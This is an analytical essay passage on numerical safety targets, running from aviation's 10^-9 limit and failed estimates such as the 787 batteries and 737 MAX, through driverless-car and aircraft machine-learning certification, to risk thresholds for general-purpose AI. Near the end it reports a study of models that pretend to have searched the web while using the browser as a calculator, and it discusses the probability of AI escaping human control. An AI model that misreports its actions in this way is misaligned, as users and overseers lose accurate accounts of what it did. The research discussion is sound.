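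Downer would point to the decades of military use. That experience surely helped, but military aircraft are far less reliable than airliners, so it could not have shown that the civil systems were good enough. Each manufacturer also wrote new software, and an older aircraft's record contained no information about the mistakes in it. Without a service record, analysis, testing and review were the only ways to find those mistakes. Fault trees and the search for shared causes of failure can improve a design by exposing a weak point, even when the final probability estimate is worth little.

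Downer does not deny this. According to the later article, rigorous analysis and oversight are "undoubtedly vital", and engineers first calculate everything they realistically can, then learn the rest from failures. This is more plausible than the 2017 claim that aviation experts "do not approach reliability through tests and models". Every successful airliner has had both the analysis and the slow evolution, so accident statistics cannot separate their contributions. Concorde comes closest to having had much analysis and little evolution, but it is only one aircraft type with one crash.

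The claim that the industry learns from its accidents also needs qualification. IATA reports that it cannot properly categorize a growing number of accidents because final investigation reports are missing or incomplete, especially for older events. These accidents may be mostly minor or in countries with weak investigators, and manufacturers often learn what happened before a report appears. But accidents that are never publicly explained contribute little to later designs.

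### Wrong rates

Most certified estimates are impossible to check, but a few have been so wrong that the error became obvious. The clearest example is the estimate for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, which had rarely been used in airliners. On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after another battery overheated, and regulators grounded the fleet.

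The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2014 that Boeing had expected a battery cell to vent, releasing hot gas and electrolyte, about once in ten million flight hours. The second such event occurred when the fleet had flown only about 52,000 hours. That is a rate of about 4 × 10^-5 per hour, nearly 400 times the prediction. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two events that early would have been about one in 70,000. Even allowing for the small number of events, the true rate was almost certainly more than 40 times the predicted rate.

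The consequences were also worse than Boeing had assumed. Its analysis assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would affect only that cell, which might give off smoke but would not start a fire. At Boston, the heat spread from cell to cell. A better estimate of how often a cell vents would not have corrected this mistake. Boeing's fix included more insulation between the cells and a steel enclosure that vents outside the plane, so that a battery can fail without endangering the aircraft.

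This case supports Downer, because the technology was new and the estimate failed almost immediately. It also shows that feedback can work well, since the predicted rate was high enough, and the events visible enough, for two events to disprove the estimate before anyone had died.

Reliability predictions can be wrong for old-fashioned equipment too. Bond reports a US Army survey of a radio that nine manufacturers built to a common design. All nine used the same military handbook to predict how long it would run between failures. One manufacturer predicted 5,765 hours, but its radio achieved 74. Another predicted 1,600, and its radio achieved 3,612. Eight of the nine predictions exceeded the Army's 1,250-hour requirement, but only two of the radios met it in the field. As Bond says, soldiers' rough handling probably explains some of the gap. But engineers were still using the same handbook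 for aircraft electronics long after its last update in 1995.

Errors of this size matter more in a redundant system, because multiplying the channels' failure rates also multiplies the errors in them. The manufacturer that achieved 74 hours was wrong by a factor of 78. If the predicted failure rates for both channels of a duplicated system were too low by that factor, the channels would fail together about 6,000 times as often as calculated.

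### Wrong assumptions and wrong classes

In other cases the failure rates were adequate, but engineers used them wrongly. Bond gives an example from a military patrol aircraft with four engines, each driving a generator. Each generator had a failure probability of 10^-5, so the fault tree gave a probability of 10^-20 for losing all four, far below the 10^-9 limit for a catastrophic condition. But crews routinely shut down two engines on long patrols to save fuel. With two generators left, the probability is 10^-10, which is still within the limit. The two also have to carry the full electrical load, and their manufacturer admitted that this would make them about ten times less reliable. That raises the probability to 10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-8, ten times over the limit. The engineers discovered this too late to change the design significantly.

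A failure mode can also be missing from the analysis. In May 1991 a thrust reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 about 15 minutes after take-off from Bangkok, and everyone on board died. Investigators never established the root cause, but their tests showed that a blocked hydraulic return line could deploy the reverser. According to the accident report, which Bond quotes, the original analysis may have overlooked this possibility.

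The 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, began with a misclassified hazard. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to the NTSB's 2019 review of the safety assessment, Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major condition. The limit for a major condition is 10^-5 per hour, ten thousand times the limit for a catastrophic one.

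Boeing based that rating on the assumption that pilots would notice the movement, counter it with the controls and, if necessary, switch off the motor that drives the stabiliser. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On both accident flights, false readings from one sensor activated MCAS and set off several warnings. The crews had to make sense of all of this at once while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

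The wrong class also exempted the function from the rule against single failures, which applies regardless of probability but only to catastrophic conditions. Because its failure was rated major, the function could depend on one sensor at a time. If that sensor had failed once in 100,000 hours, exactly as an analysis predicted, it would have met the limit for a major condition, but the aircraft would still have been dangerous. If the failure had been rated catastrophic, the design would have violated both the probability limit and the single-failure rule, whatever the sensor's exact failure rate.

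The NTSB had already questioned such assumptions in Boeing's fault tree for the rudder on later 737s, which it examined after a 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994. According to Bond, Boeing had calculated that a jammed valve combined with a loss of engine power would be catastrophic only during seven seconds around take-off. The NTSB objected that this assumed the pilot would always react immediately and correctly.

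The table separates the errors in these cases by what would have corrected them.

| Case | Error | Would a more accurate failure rate have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 batteries | Cells vented far more often than predicted, and the heat spread | No; it would have exposed the poor reliability but not the risk of fire |
| Patrol aircraft generators | The analysis assumed four lightly loaded generators | No; it also had to describe how crews flew the aircraft |
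| Lauda Air 767 | The analysis may have missed a way for the reverser to deploy | No; a failure that is not in the analysis has no rate |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing rated a catastrophic condition as major | No; the condition would still have had the wrong limit |

The MAX is awkward for Downer's theory. The 737 dates from the 1960s, and few airliners have evolved more gradually or have a longer service record. MCAS looked like a small addition to a familiar aircraft, and regulators lean on past experience in exactly that situation. Downer acknowledges that rules cannot fully define what counts as a light modification, and blames the crashes on avoidable shortcomings in the design. That is fair, but then design stability protects passengers only if somebody recognises which small changes are important. The lesson of the first crash also came too slowly to prevent the second, which happened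 less than five months later, before Boeing had changed the software.

Downer sees evidence of a similar decline in an accident over Oregon in January 2024, when a 737 MAX 9 lost a door plug, apparently because somebody had not fitted the bolts. No probability calculation covers that kind of mistake, and the accident did not require an obscure combination of events.

### Checking predictions in service

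Component failure rates, unlike the final 10^-9, are easy to check once an aircraft is flying. Bond's central complaint was that manufacturers seldom checked them. After certification, the safety case was "gathering dust on the shelf". The designers had moved to other projects, and nobody tried to revisit it using actual failures. Airlines shared some data with each other and with the aircraft manufacturers, but the suppliers who made the equipment, and could have corrected it, often heard little.

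An FAA-led study of certification, which Bond summarises, found much the same. No reliable process ensured that the assumptions in safety assessments remained valid in operation and maintenance, and there was no widely accepted way to search service data for signs of a future accident. Bond describes a generator with a guaranteed 15,000 hours between failures that did well at first, then fell far below the guarantee about two years after it entered service. Some faults occurred much more often than predicted, and others stopped the unit when engineers had not expected them to. Unless somebody reruns the fault tree with the new rates, an aircraft can drift outside its limits without anyone knowing.

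Bond proposed a shared database that would record each failure, update the component's failure rate and check automatically whether the system still met its targets. He was promoting a system of his own design, and some of his evidence is anecdotal, but comparing failure rates in service with the targets is an obvious step. SAE had already issued a recommended practice for assessing safety in service, ARP5150, in 2003.

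Regulators have since strengthened the general duty to learn from events. A European regulation of 2014 requires aviation organisations to report and analyse safety occurrences, and in 2024 the FAA extended its requirement for safety management systems, which already applied to airlines, to aircraft manufacturers. Both should make it harder to ignore a component that keeps failing. But they deal with hazards in general, and neither sets up the automatic comparison of predicted and observed rates that Bond had in mind.

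Even perfect feedback from service would verify only part of the calculation. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, with two control channels per aircraft that each fail once in 100,000 hours, engineers would see about 60 channel failures a year. They would know within months if the predicted rate was badly wrong. But to meet the 10^-9 limit, no more than about one in 20,000 of these failures may disable both channels. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 60,000 failures without a double loss, or about a thousand years of service at 60 failures a year.

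## Numerical targets for automated driving and for machine learning in aircraft

Developers of driverless cars have borrowed the 10^-9 figure from aviation, and aviation regulators have to decide how it applies to neural networks in aircraft. In both fields the AI has a limited task, such as driving on certain streets or finding a runway in a camera image, so engineers can define a failure more easily than for general-purpose models.

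### Mobileye's target for driverless cars

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which develops automated driving systems, put the probability of a death at 10^-6 per hour of human driving. They thought it reasonable to assume that society would want machines to cut this rate by a factor of a thousand, to 10^-9 per hour, before letting them replace human drivers. In a footnote, they wrote that air bags and aviation standards had inspired the estimate, and they described 10^-9 as the probability that a wing spontaneously detaches from an aircraft in mid-air.

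The footnote misdescribes the aviation standard, because Section 25.1309 does not cover wings, although Lundberg once proposed 10^-9 as the share for all fatal fatigue failures. More importantly, aviation's 10^-9 limits the probability of a single failure condition, while Mobileye's limits the whole risk. Both derivations start at 10^-6 and divide by a thousand, but for different reasons.

| | Airliner systems | Mobileye's driverless car |
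|---|---|---|
| Starting rate per hour | 10^-6 serious accidents | 10^-6 deaths |
| Share attributed to systems | 10% | No separate share |
| Improvement required | None | 1,000 times |
| Division among failure conditions | 100 equal shares | None |
| Resulting limit on the total | 10^-7 | 10^-9 |
| Resulting limit on one failure condition | 10^-9 | Not stated |

Mobileye's total is a hundred times lower than aviation's total for system failures, and about 46 times lower than the rate of fatal accidents from all causes for large jets between 2016 and 2025. If engineers divided it among 100 failure conditions, as the British regulators did with aviation's total, each condition would get 10^-11 per hour.

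Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are also inconsistent about which deaths count. They first apply 10^-9 to any death in an hour of driving, and later to deaths that result from an unsafe decision by the car. They point out that a car surrounded by other vehicles may be unable to escape a crash caused by someone else. Careless human drivers could therefore keep the rate for all deaths above 10^-9 even if the automated car never made a mistake.

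Mobileye's paper offers no evidence that the public would insist on a thousandfold improvement, and waiting for it could lead to more deaths. In a billion hours of driving, humans would cause 1,000 deaths at the rate Mobileye gives, a system with 10^-7 deaths per hour would cause 100, and one with 10^-9 would cause one. If a regulator kept the 10^-7 system off the road until it reached 10^-9, 900 more people would die for every billion hours that humans drove in the meantime. On the other hand, a million cars that each drive 3,000 hours a year would still kill 300 people a year at 10^-7. If Lundberg was right that people respond to the number of disasters and not the rate, a manufacturer might need a rate much lower than 10^-7 to keep the public's confidence.

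Mobileye's researchers did not expect anyone to demonstrate a rate of 10^-9 per hour by driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 10^9 hours is 30 billion miles. Even that would not be enough, because a system with an accident probability of p has at least a 14 per cent chance of completing 1/p trials without an accident, and about a 37 per cent chance when p is very small. An inadequate system could therefore produce the same result as a perfect one. By the 3/T rule, 95 per cent confidence requires 90 billion miles without an accident. The researchers add that changing a single line of the planning software would restart the count.

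They also reject simulation as a solution. Engineers might confirm that a simulator correctly predicts the accident rate of one version of the software, but a new version might, with a probability of 10^-8, behave in an odd way that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The earlier check did not test how the simulator represents people's reactions to that behaviour, so the simulator could miss the crash.

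Their alternative separates decisions from perception. For decisions, they propose mathematical rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which define the care a driver owes to others. If the car follows the rules, it should never cause an accident through its own decisions. For perception, at least two independent sensing subsystems would have to detect each object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that engineers could then support the 10^-9 target with about 10^5 hours of recorded driving.

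A simplified calculation shows how so little data might be enough. If one subsystem makes no dangerous error in 10^5 hours, its error rate is probably below 3 × 10^-5 per hour. The probability that two independent subsystems with that rate both make an error in the same hour is 9 × 10^-10. Aircraft engineers use the same multiplication in fault trees, where it also depends on the errors being independent. If more than about one error in 30,000 affected both subsystems, the result would exceed 10^-9. Heavy rain, for example, can degrade cameras and laser sensors together.

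The two industries also apply their numbers to different kinds of fault. Mobileye's researchers leave broken hardware and software bugs to existing automotive standards, and apply their figure mainly to unsafe decisions a car makes when everything is working. Aviation regulators had declined to quantify that kind of error.

### The European criterion and the UN regulation

The European Union has a looser number in its rules for approving fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking account of accident data where available, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. A footnote gives 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation as an "indicative" criterion for bringing such a system to market, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars.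 A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

The criterion is still in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking but left the criterion and its footnote unchanged.

The regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is the same "no worse" policy that the JAA adopted for aircraft systems. But the European Commission does not show how it got from the accident data to 10^-7. If 10^-7 is the rate for human drivers in the EU, it is a tenth of the rate Mobileye took from American statistics. Safer roads, professional drivers or rounding might explain some of the gap. If the target includes a safety margin, the footnote does not give its size. A manufacturer therefore can't tell whether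 meeting 10^-7 would make its vehicle as safe as a human driver or several times safer.

The figure happens to equal aviation's total for system failures, but it also covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in fog. The part of the regulation containing the criterion deals with both malfunctions and these other hazards.

Approval depends on much more than the numerical target. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. Authorities test the most relevant scenarios, assess the manufacturer's safety argument, audit its safety management and check whether its simulations are credible. The manufacturer must also report on safety after the vehicle enters service.

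A large advantage of a 10^-7 target over 10^-9 is that a fleet can check it within a few years. Except for valet parking, EU rules limit registrations of each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 a year. If a manufacturer registered 1,500 at the start of each year and ran each one for 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would accumulate 30 million hours in a little over three years. If nobody had died by then, the manufacturer could claim 10^-7 with 95 per cent confidence. Claiming 10^-9 with the same confidence would require 3 billion hours without a death, which would take more than 35 years at the same rates of registration and use.

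The newest international rule relies less on such numbers. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's review of an earlier draft, notes that the draft did not prescribe a single "bright-line performance metric".

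This approach avoids requiring a demonstration that nobody can give. But it leaves more to each authority's judgement, so two authorities could accept quite different levels of risk based on similar arguments.

### What 270 million driverless miles can support

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in September 2026 that its vehicles had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco by the end of June. Compared with human drivers, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or worse.

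The announcement does not count deaths separately, but Waymo's other figures limit how many crashes could have been fatal. According to Waymo's dashboard, by March 2026 the fleet had driven about 220 million miles and had 47 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94 per cent. That implies about 50 such crashes for human drivers and about three for the fleet. The percentage for June also implies about three for the fleet, so at most about three of its crashes were fatal.

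At 30 miles per hour, 270 million miles is 9 million hours. With no fatal crashes in that time, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate would be 3.3 × 10^-7 per hour. With three, it would be 8.6 × 10^-7. In either case the record supports a rate below Mobileye's figure for human drivers but does not show that the rate meets the European criterion. The table shows how much driving without a fatal crash would be needed to demonstrate each target. The last column assumes 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's pace between March and June 2026.

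| Target, per hour | Hours without a fatal crash for 95% confidence | Miles at 30 mph | Time at 200 million miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6, Mobileye's human rate | 3 million | 90 million | About 5 months |
| 10^-7, the EU's indicative criterion | 30 million | 900 million | 4.5 years |
| 10^-9, Mobileye's target | 3 billion | 90 billion | 450 years |

The fleet is growing, so driving 900 million miles may take less time than this. Driving 90 billion miles would still require a far larger fleet, and each fatal crash would increase the distance required.

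These bounds make it seem more certain than it is that the fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers, because the human rate of 10^-6 fatal crashes per hour is a rounded figure. If it is right, humans would have had about nine fatal crashes in 9 million hours, with only about a 2 per cent chance of three or fewer. If the true human rate on these streets is a third of that, humans would have had about three, and the record could not distinguish the fleet from ordinary drivers. At an assumed speed of 15 miles per hour, the same distance would take twice as many hours and every bound would halve, but so would the human rate per hour.

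The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, because these crashes are more common. If the human benchmark is accurate, three crashes where humans would have had 50 are consistent with a true reduction of between about 82 and 99 per cent. Deaths may not fall by the same proportion, because a driverless car might be excellent at avoiding ordinary collisions but have an unusual fault that kills. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar objection when developers count the times a safety driver has to take over and treat these as near-accidents. They doubt that near-accidents and accidents are related in the same way in rare, difficult cases.

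The total also combines different versions of the system. In the summer of 2026, Waymo was moving its sixth-generation system to a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. Restarting the count after every software change would prevent a manufacturer that regularly updates its cars from ever building up a record, but never restarting it would let the manufacturer claim credit for miles driven by software that no longer exists. Conservative Bayesian methods are a compromise. Engineers start with a modest claim, for example that the new version is probably no worse than the old, and combine the failure-free miles with the least favourable prior consistent with that claim.

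### Why a trained network fits neither aviation route

Aircraft manufacturers show compliance by combining measured failure rates for hardware with development assurance for software. A neural network is a program whose outputs depend on numerical weights, often millions of them. Engineers set the weights by running a training procedure that adjusts them until the network's outputs match a large set of examples.

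The first route fails because a network, like other software, does not wear out. The computer that runs it can break, but the computer's failure rate does not show whether the network recognises a runway.

The second route fails because nobody can trace each weight to a written requirement. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that the intended behaviour comes from the training data instead of a list of requirements. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

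They also point out that the usual measures of test coverage lose their meaning for neural networks. A test of ordinary software exercises some parts of the code and leaves others untouched, so engineers can look for the gaps. In a network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can produce 100 per cent coverage. Coverage testing therefore loses the benefits that Rushby found in it for conventional code.

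Neural networks have a measurable error rate, which conventional software usually lacks. Engineers can show a network a million labelled images and count the wrong answers. Converting errors per image into failures per flight hour is difficult, however, so engineers cannot easily enter a network's error rate in a fault tree as they would a pump's failure rate.

Suppose a network looks for the runway in ten images a second and is wrong on one image in 10,000. It processes 36,000 images an hour, so it makes 3.6 errors an hour. The designers might decide that only three wrong answers in a row are dangerous. If the errors were independent, this would happen about 3.6 × 10^-8 times per hour. But consecutive images are nearly identical, and whatever caused an error in one is probably still there in the next. If one error in ten lasted for three images, the dangerous event would happen 0.36 times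 per hour, ten million times as often as the independent calculation predicts.

Requiring a more accurate network doesn't solve the problem either. If a single wrong answer could be catastrophic, a limit of 10^-9 per hour would allow about three errors in 10^14 images. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a network meets this limit, engineers would need about 10^14 independent, correctly labelled images that represent everything the aircraft might encounter.

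### What the aviation authorities propose

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA keeps the existing level of acceptable risk, so a system that uses AI should pose no more risk than an equivalent traditional one. The probability limits for failure conditions therefore do not change, and the question is what evidence a manufacturer can give that a system meets them.

EASA's approach starts with "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to cover the training data, the learning process and the finished model. Where the safety assessment requires numbers, the manufacturer chooses performance metrics and uses them to estimate conservatively how often each type of failure will occur. The manufacturer begins with the model's error rate on the data used to develop it, then adds a margin for how much worse the model may perform on new data.

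The resulting error rate is an average, so the network may still do badly in particular conditions. EASA therefore suggests looking for operating conditions in which errors cluster. It also wants monitors that detect inputs outside the conditions the network was designed for, but acknowledges that this is much harder for images than for simple sensor readings. In a footnote, the agency concedes that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more investigation.

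Duplicating the network does not easily solve the problem, because two networks trained on similar images may fail on the same ones, just as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on some of the same test cases. Where a design relies on independent channels, EASA wants the manufacturer to check, for example, that the channels' errors are uncorrelated.

Because of these gaps, EASA will at first accept machine learning only in items below development levels A and B, the two strictest. The manufacturer also may not assign a lower level to an item just because it sits inside a larger system. The agency intends to revisit the limit as it gains experience.

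SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, have worked on a joint standard since 2019. The seventh draft, which they presented to an FAA meeting in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), sets the same ceiling of level C and covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The committee had planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee's members have not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

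The committee treats the computer hardware as failing at random, but the model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The same presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and the acceptance of some error. These positions are hard to reconcile unless "correct" means only that the model met its threshold. A network required to find the runway in 99.9 per cent of images would be correct in this sense even if it missed one in a thousand, and the safety assessment would still have to account for those misses.

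The FAA has been more reluctant to rely on the development process. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency wants more evaluation of the finished model and has listed characteristics for which applicants should set requirements. These include the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

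The FAA has the stronger position on this point. Nobody has established how much a given training procedure reduces dangerous errors, whereas engineers can measure a finished model's error rate directly, down to the level their test data can support. A good process is still necessary, because a test is worthless if its images do not represent real flights.

So far the FAA has worked case by case. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a calculation that needed more computing power. The company chose a level D function that leaves the decision to the pilot. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating limits, its training data and its test results. They then agreed in an issue paper on how to show compliance. The FAA uses issue papers to settle how existing rules apply to something new. This case shows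 that a neural network can pass through the existing system, but not that the same method would work for flight controls.

Paul, Prince and colleagues describe another approach in a report for the FAA, building the case around "Overarching Properties" that any acceptable product should have, such as doing what its users need and doing nothing else that is harmful. Manufacturers would not have to meet objectives written for conventional code, but they would still need evidence that a network has those properties.

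None of these proposals sets a separate probability limit for a learned component. EASA leaves the applicant to choose metrics and thresholds, and the FAA lists quantities without assigning them values. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence proportionate to the risk and also gives no figure.

Level C corresponds to a limit of 10^-5 per flight hour, so the restriction mostly confines learned components, for now, to functions whose required failure rate a manufacturer could test directly. EASA bases the restriction on its limited experience and the lack of accepted methods, not on whether the rate can be tested.

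EASA (2026) consulted until August on a new issue of its concept paper that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present. Without a pilot to catch a network's mistakes, a wrong answer that is minor today could become hazardous or catastrophic.

In the 2024 paper, EASA also asks manufacturers to plan how they will check their assumptions in service. They should record operational data, set thresholds that trigger an investigation, and look for signs that real conditions have drifted from those in the training data. EASA suggests rerunning the original safety analysis with the new data, much as Bond had wanted manufacturers to do for every component.

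## Numerical targets for general-purpose AI models

Failures are much harder to define for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, because people use them for almost anything. The worst harms experts fear, such as an AI system escaping human control, also have no accident record. A few researchers have proposed numerical limits on such risks, but regulators and developers have mostly set limits on what a model can do before it needs extra safeguards.

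### Proposed limits on risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving a novice real help with a weapon. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. In their example, a company that releases a model might be accepting a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon with the model's help.

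They cite aviation's 10^-9 per flight hour as a precedent, along with the limits for British nuclear plants, under which a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 10^-4 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 10^-6. The aviation and nuclear figures are not directly comparable, because the aviation figure covers one failure condition and the nuclear figures cover a person's total risk of death from a plant.

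Koessler and colleagues advised companies to choose risk thresholds, use them to decide which capabilities should trigger which safeguards, and then base decisions mainly on those capabilities, because risk estimates were still too unreliable. They did not propose a number for AI, and they thought regulators had the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell takes one in ten million per year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. He argues that the acceptable chance of human extinction must then be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. By this standard, he says, today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

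Those multiples imply a current risk of about one in 1,000. The same article reports much higher estimates of the risk of catastrophe from the heads of AI companies, including 10 per cent from Google's Sundar Pichai and 25 per cent from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. These estimates are compatible with one in 1,000 if Russell means the risk in one year, since 10 per cent spread evenly over a century is about one in 1,000 a year. If he means the total risk, 10 per cent is at least ten million times the acceptable level.

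How much stricter the limit should be for extinction than for a meltdown is also a judgement. Russell makes it 10 to 100 times stricter, while the FAA makes its limit 100 times stricter for an event that destroys an airliner than for one that kills a few people. If the limit had to fall in proportion to the number of deaths, and a meltdown killed 1,000 people, the limit for extinction would be about 10^-14 a year, which is stricter than Russell's figures. NDTV reports that Russell asked governments more generally to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", which would give AI something like aviation's severity scale.

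Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to calculate the risk before anyone debates the limit. He and three students proposed a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who approved the first nuclear test after calculating the odds of a runaway fusion reaction. An archived news story on News Sniffer, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives those odds as slightly less than one in three million. According to PC Gamer, Tegmark's own figure for the threat from a highly advanced AI is 90 per cent. Compton's colleagues could work from the measured physics of nuclear reactions, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system would behave once it could escape control.

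### The EU code and the companies' frameworks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so its role is similar to that of the FAA's advisory circular. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

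Under the code, a developer must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the estimate may be a word such as "moderate". The developer must also define measurable risk tiers in advance. These must refer to the model's capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. The developer then applies a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that did not reveal everything the model can do. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

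The code sets no maximum probability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but that fixing the criteria in advance stops them from relaxing their standards just before a release. Aircraft manufacturers can't choose their own limit, because the regulator sets it for everyone.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying law by demanding documents, obtaining access to models and ordering corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

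Developers also publish their own safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and frameworks from Meta and xAI. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, developers usually compare test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself. Companies that have signed the EU code must keep capability tiers in their frameworks.

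| Source of the limit | What it limits | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Likelihood and severity of harm, as a guide to setting capability thresholds | None proposed |
| Russell | Human extinction | 10^-8 to 10^-9 |
| Tegmark | Loss of control over AI | None; companies should calculate the probability |
| EU code | Model capabilities, in tiers that the developer defines | None |
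| Companies' frameworks | Mostly model capabilities | Generally none |

### For and against a number

A limit on risk addresses what people care about. A capability threshold might be too high or too low, and nobody could tell without some idea of the harm that would follow. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk it finds. The limit also helps a company spend its safety budget consistently across hazards. Because it doesn't specify how to meet the limit, a company can drop a safeguard that proves useless.

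Their main argument against numerical limits is that the risks are extremely hard to estimate. If the estimates for two models could each be wrong by a factor of a thousand, the company can't use a numerical limit to determine which one is safe to release. A limit also creates an incentive to produce low estimates. Concorde's engineers had the same problem, even though they had failure rates for the parts. Finally, someone has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits for a technology that has many of both.

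Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which companies use risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds. A company still has to estimate how much harm a given capability would cause, but it can do so before it has a finished model waiting for release, when there is less pressure to reach a convenient answer.

### The derivation applied to a general-purpose model

The table lists the premises behind aviation's 10^-9 and shows what an AI developer would have for each.

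| Premise | Airliners | General-purpose model | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accident rate | About 10^-6 per hour | Measurable for common misbehaviour; no record for catastrophes | An openly chosen level of acceptable risk |
| Share due to the system | About 10% | Unknown, because people and other tools contribute | The risk that the model adds |
| List of catastrophic failure conditions | Assumed to number about 100 | Open-ended | Broad classes of harm, plus a reserve for the unforeseen |
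| Unit of exposure | Flight hour | No natural unit | A different unit for each hazard |
| No catastrophic single failure | Separate rule | No general equivalent | Assume that the model misbehaves and limit the damage |

Developers do have a baseline for ordinary misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. One was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this about 35 times per 100,000 conversations. A developer could require its next model not to exceed that rate.

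The same policy fails for catastrophes. A new model may be able to cause a harm that no earlier model could, in which case the old rate was zero and gives no basis for setting an acceptable level. Somebody then has to choose that level directly, as Russell does. Even for familiar harms, a constant rate means more incidents as use grows, which was Lundberg's objection in aviation.

Attributing harm to the model is difficult because a person is often involved. Suppose 2 per cent of attempts at a certain fraud succeed without AI and 3 per cent succeed with it. The model then accounts for one in three successes among fraudsters who use it, but an investigator could not tell from a single case whether the fraud would have succeeded without it. The biological weapon example avoids this difficulty by setting a limit on the increase in risk. To measure that increase, researchers need experiments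 that compare people with and without the model, but for a real weapon they can test only harmless parts of the task.

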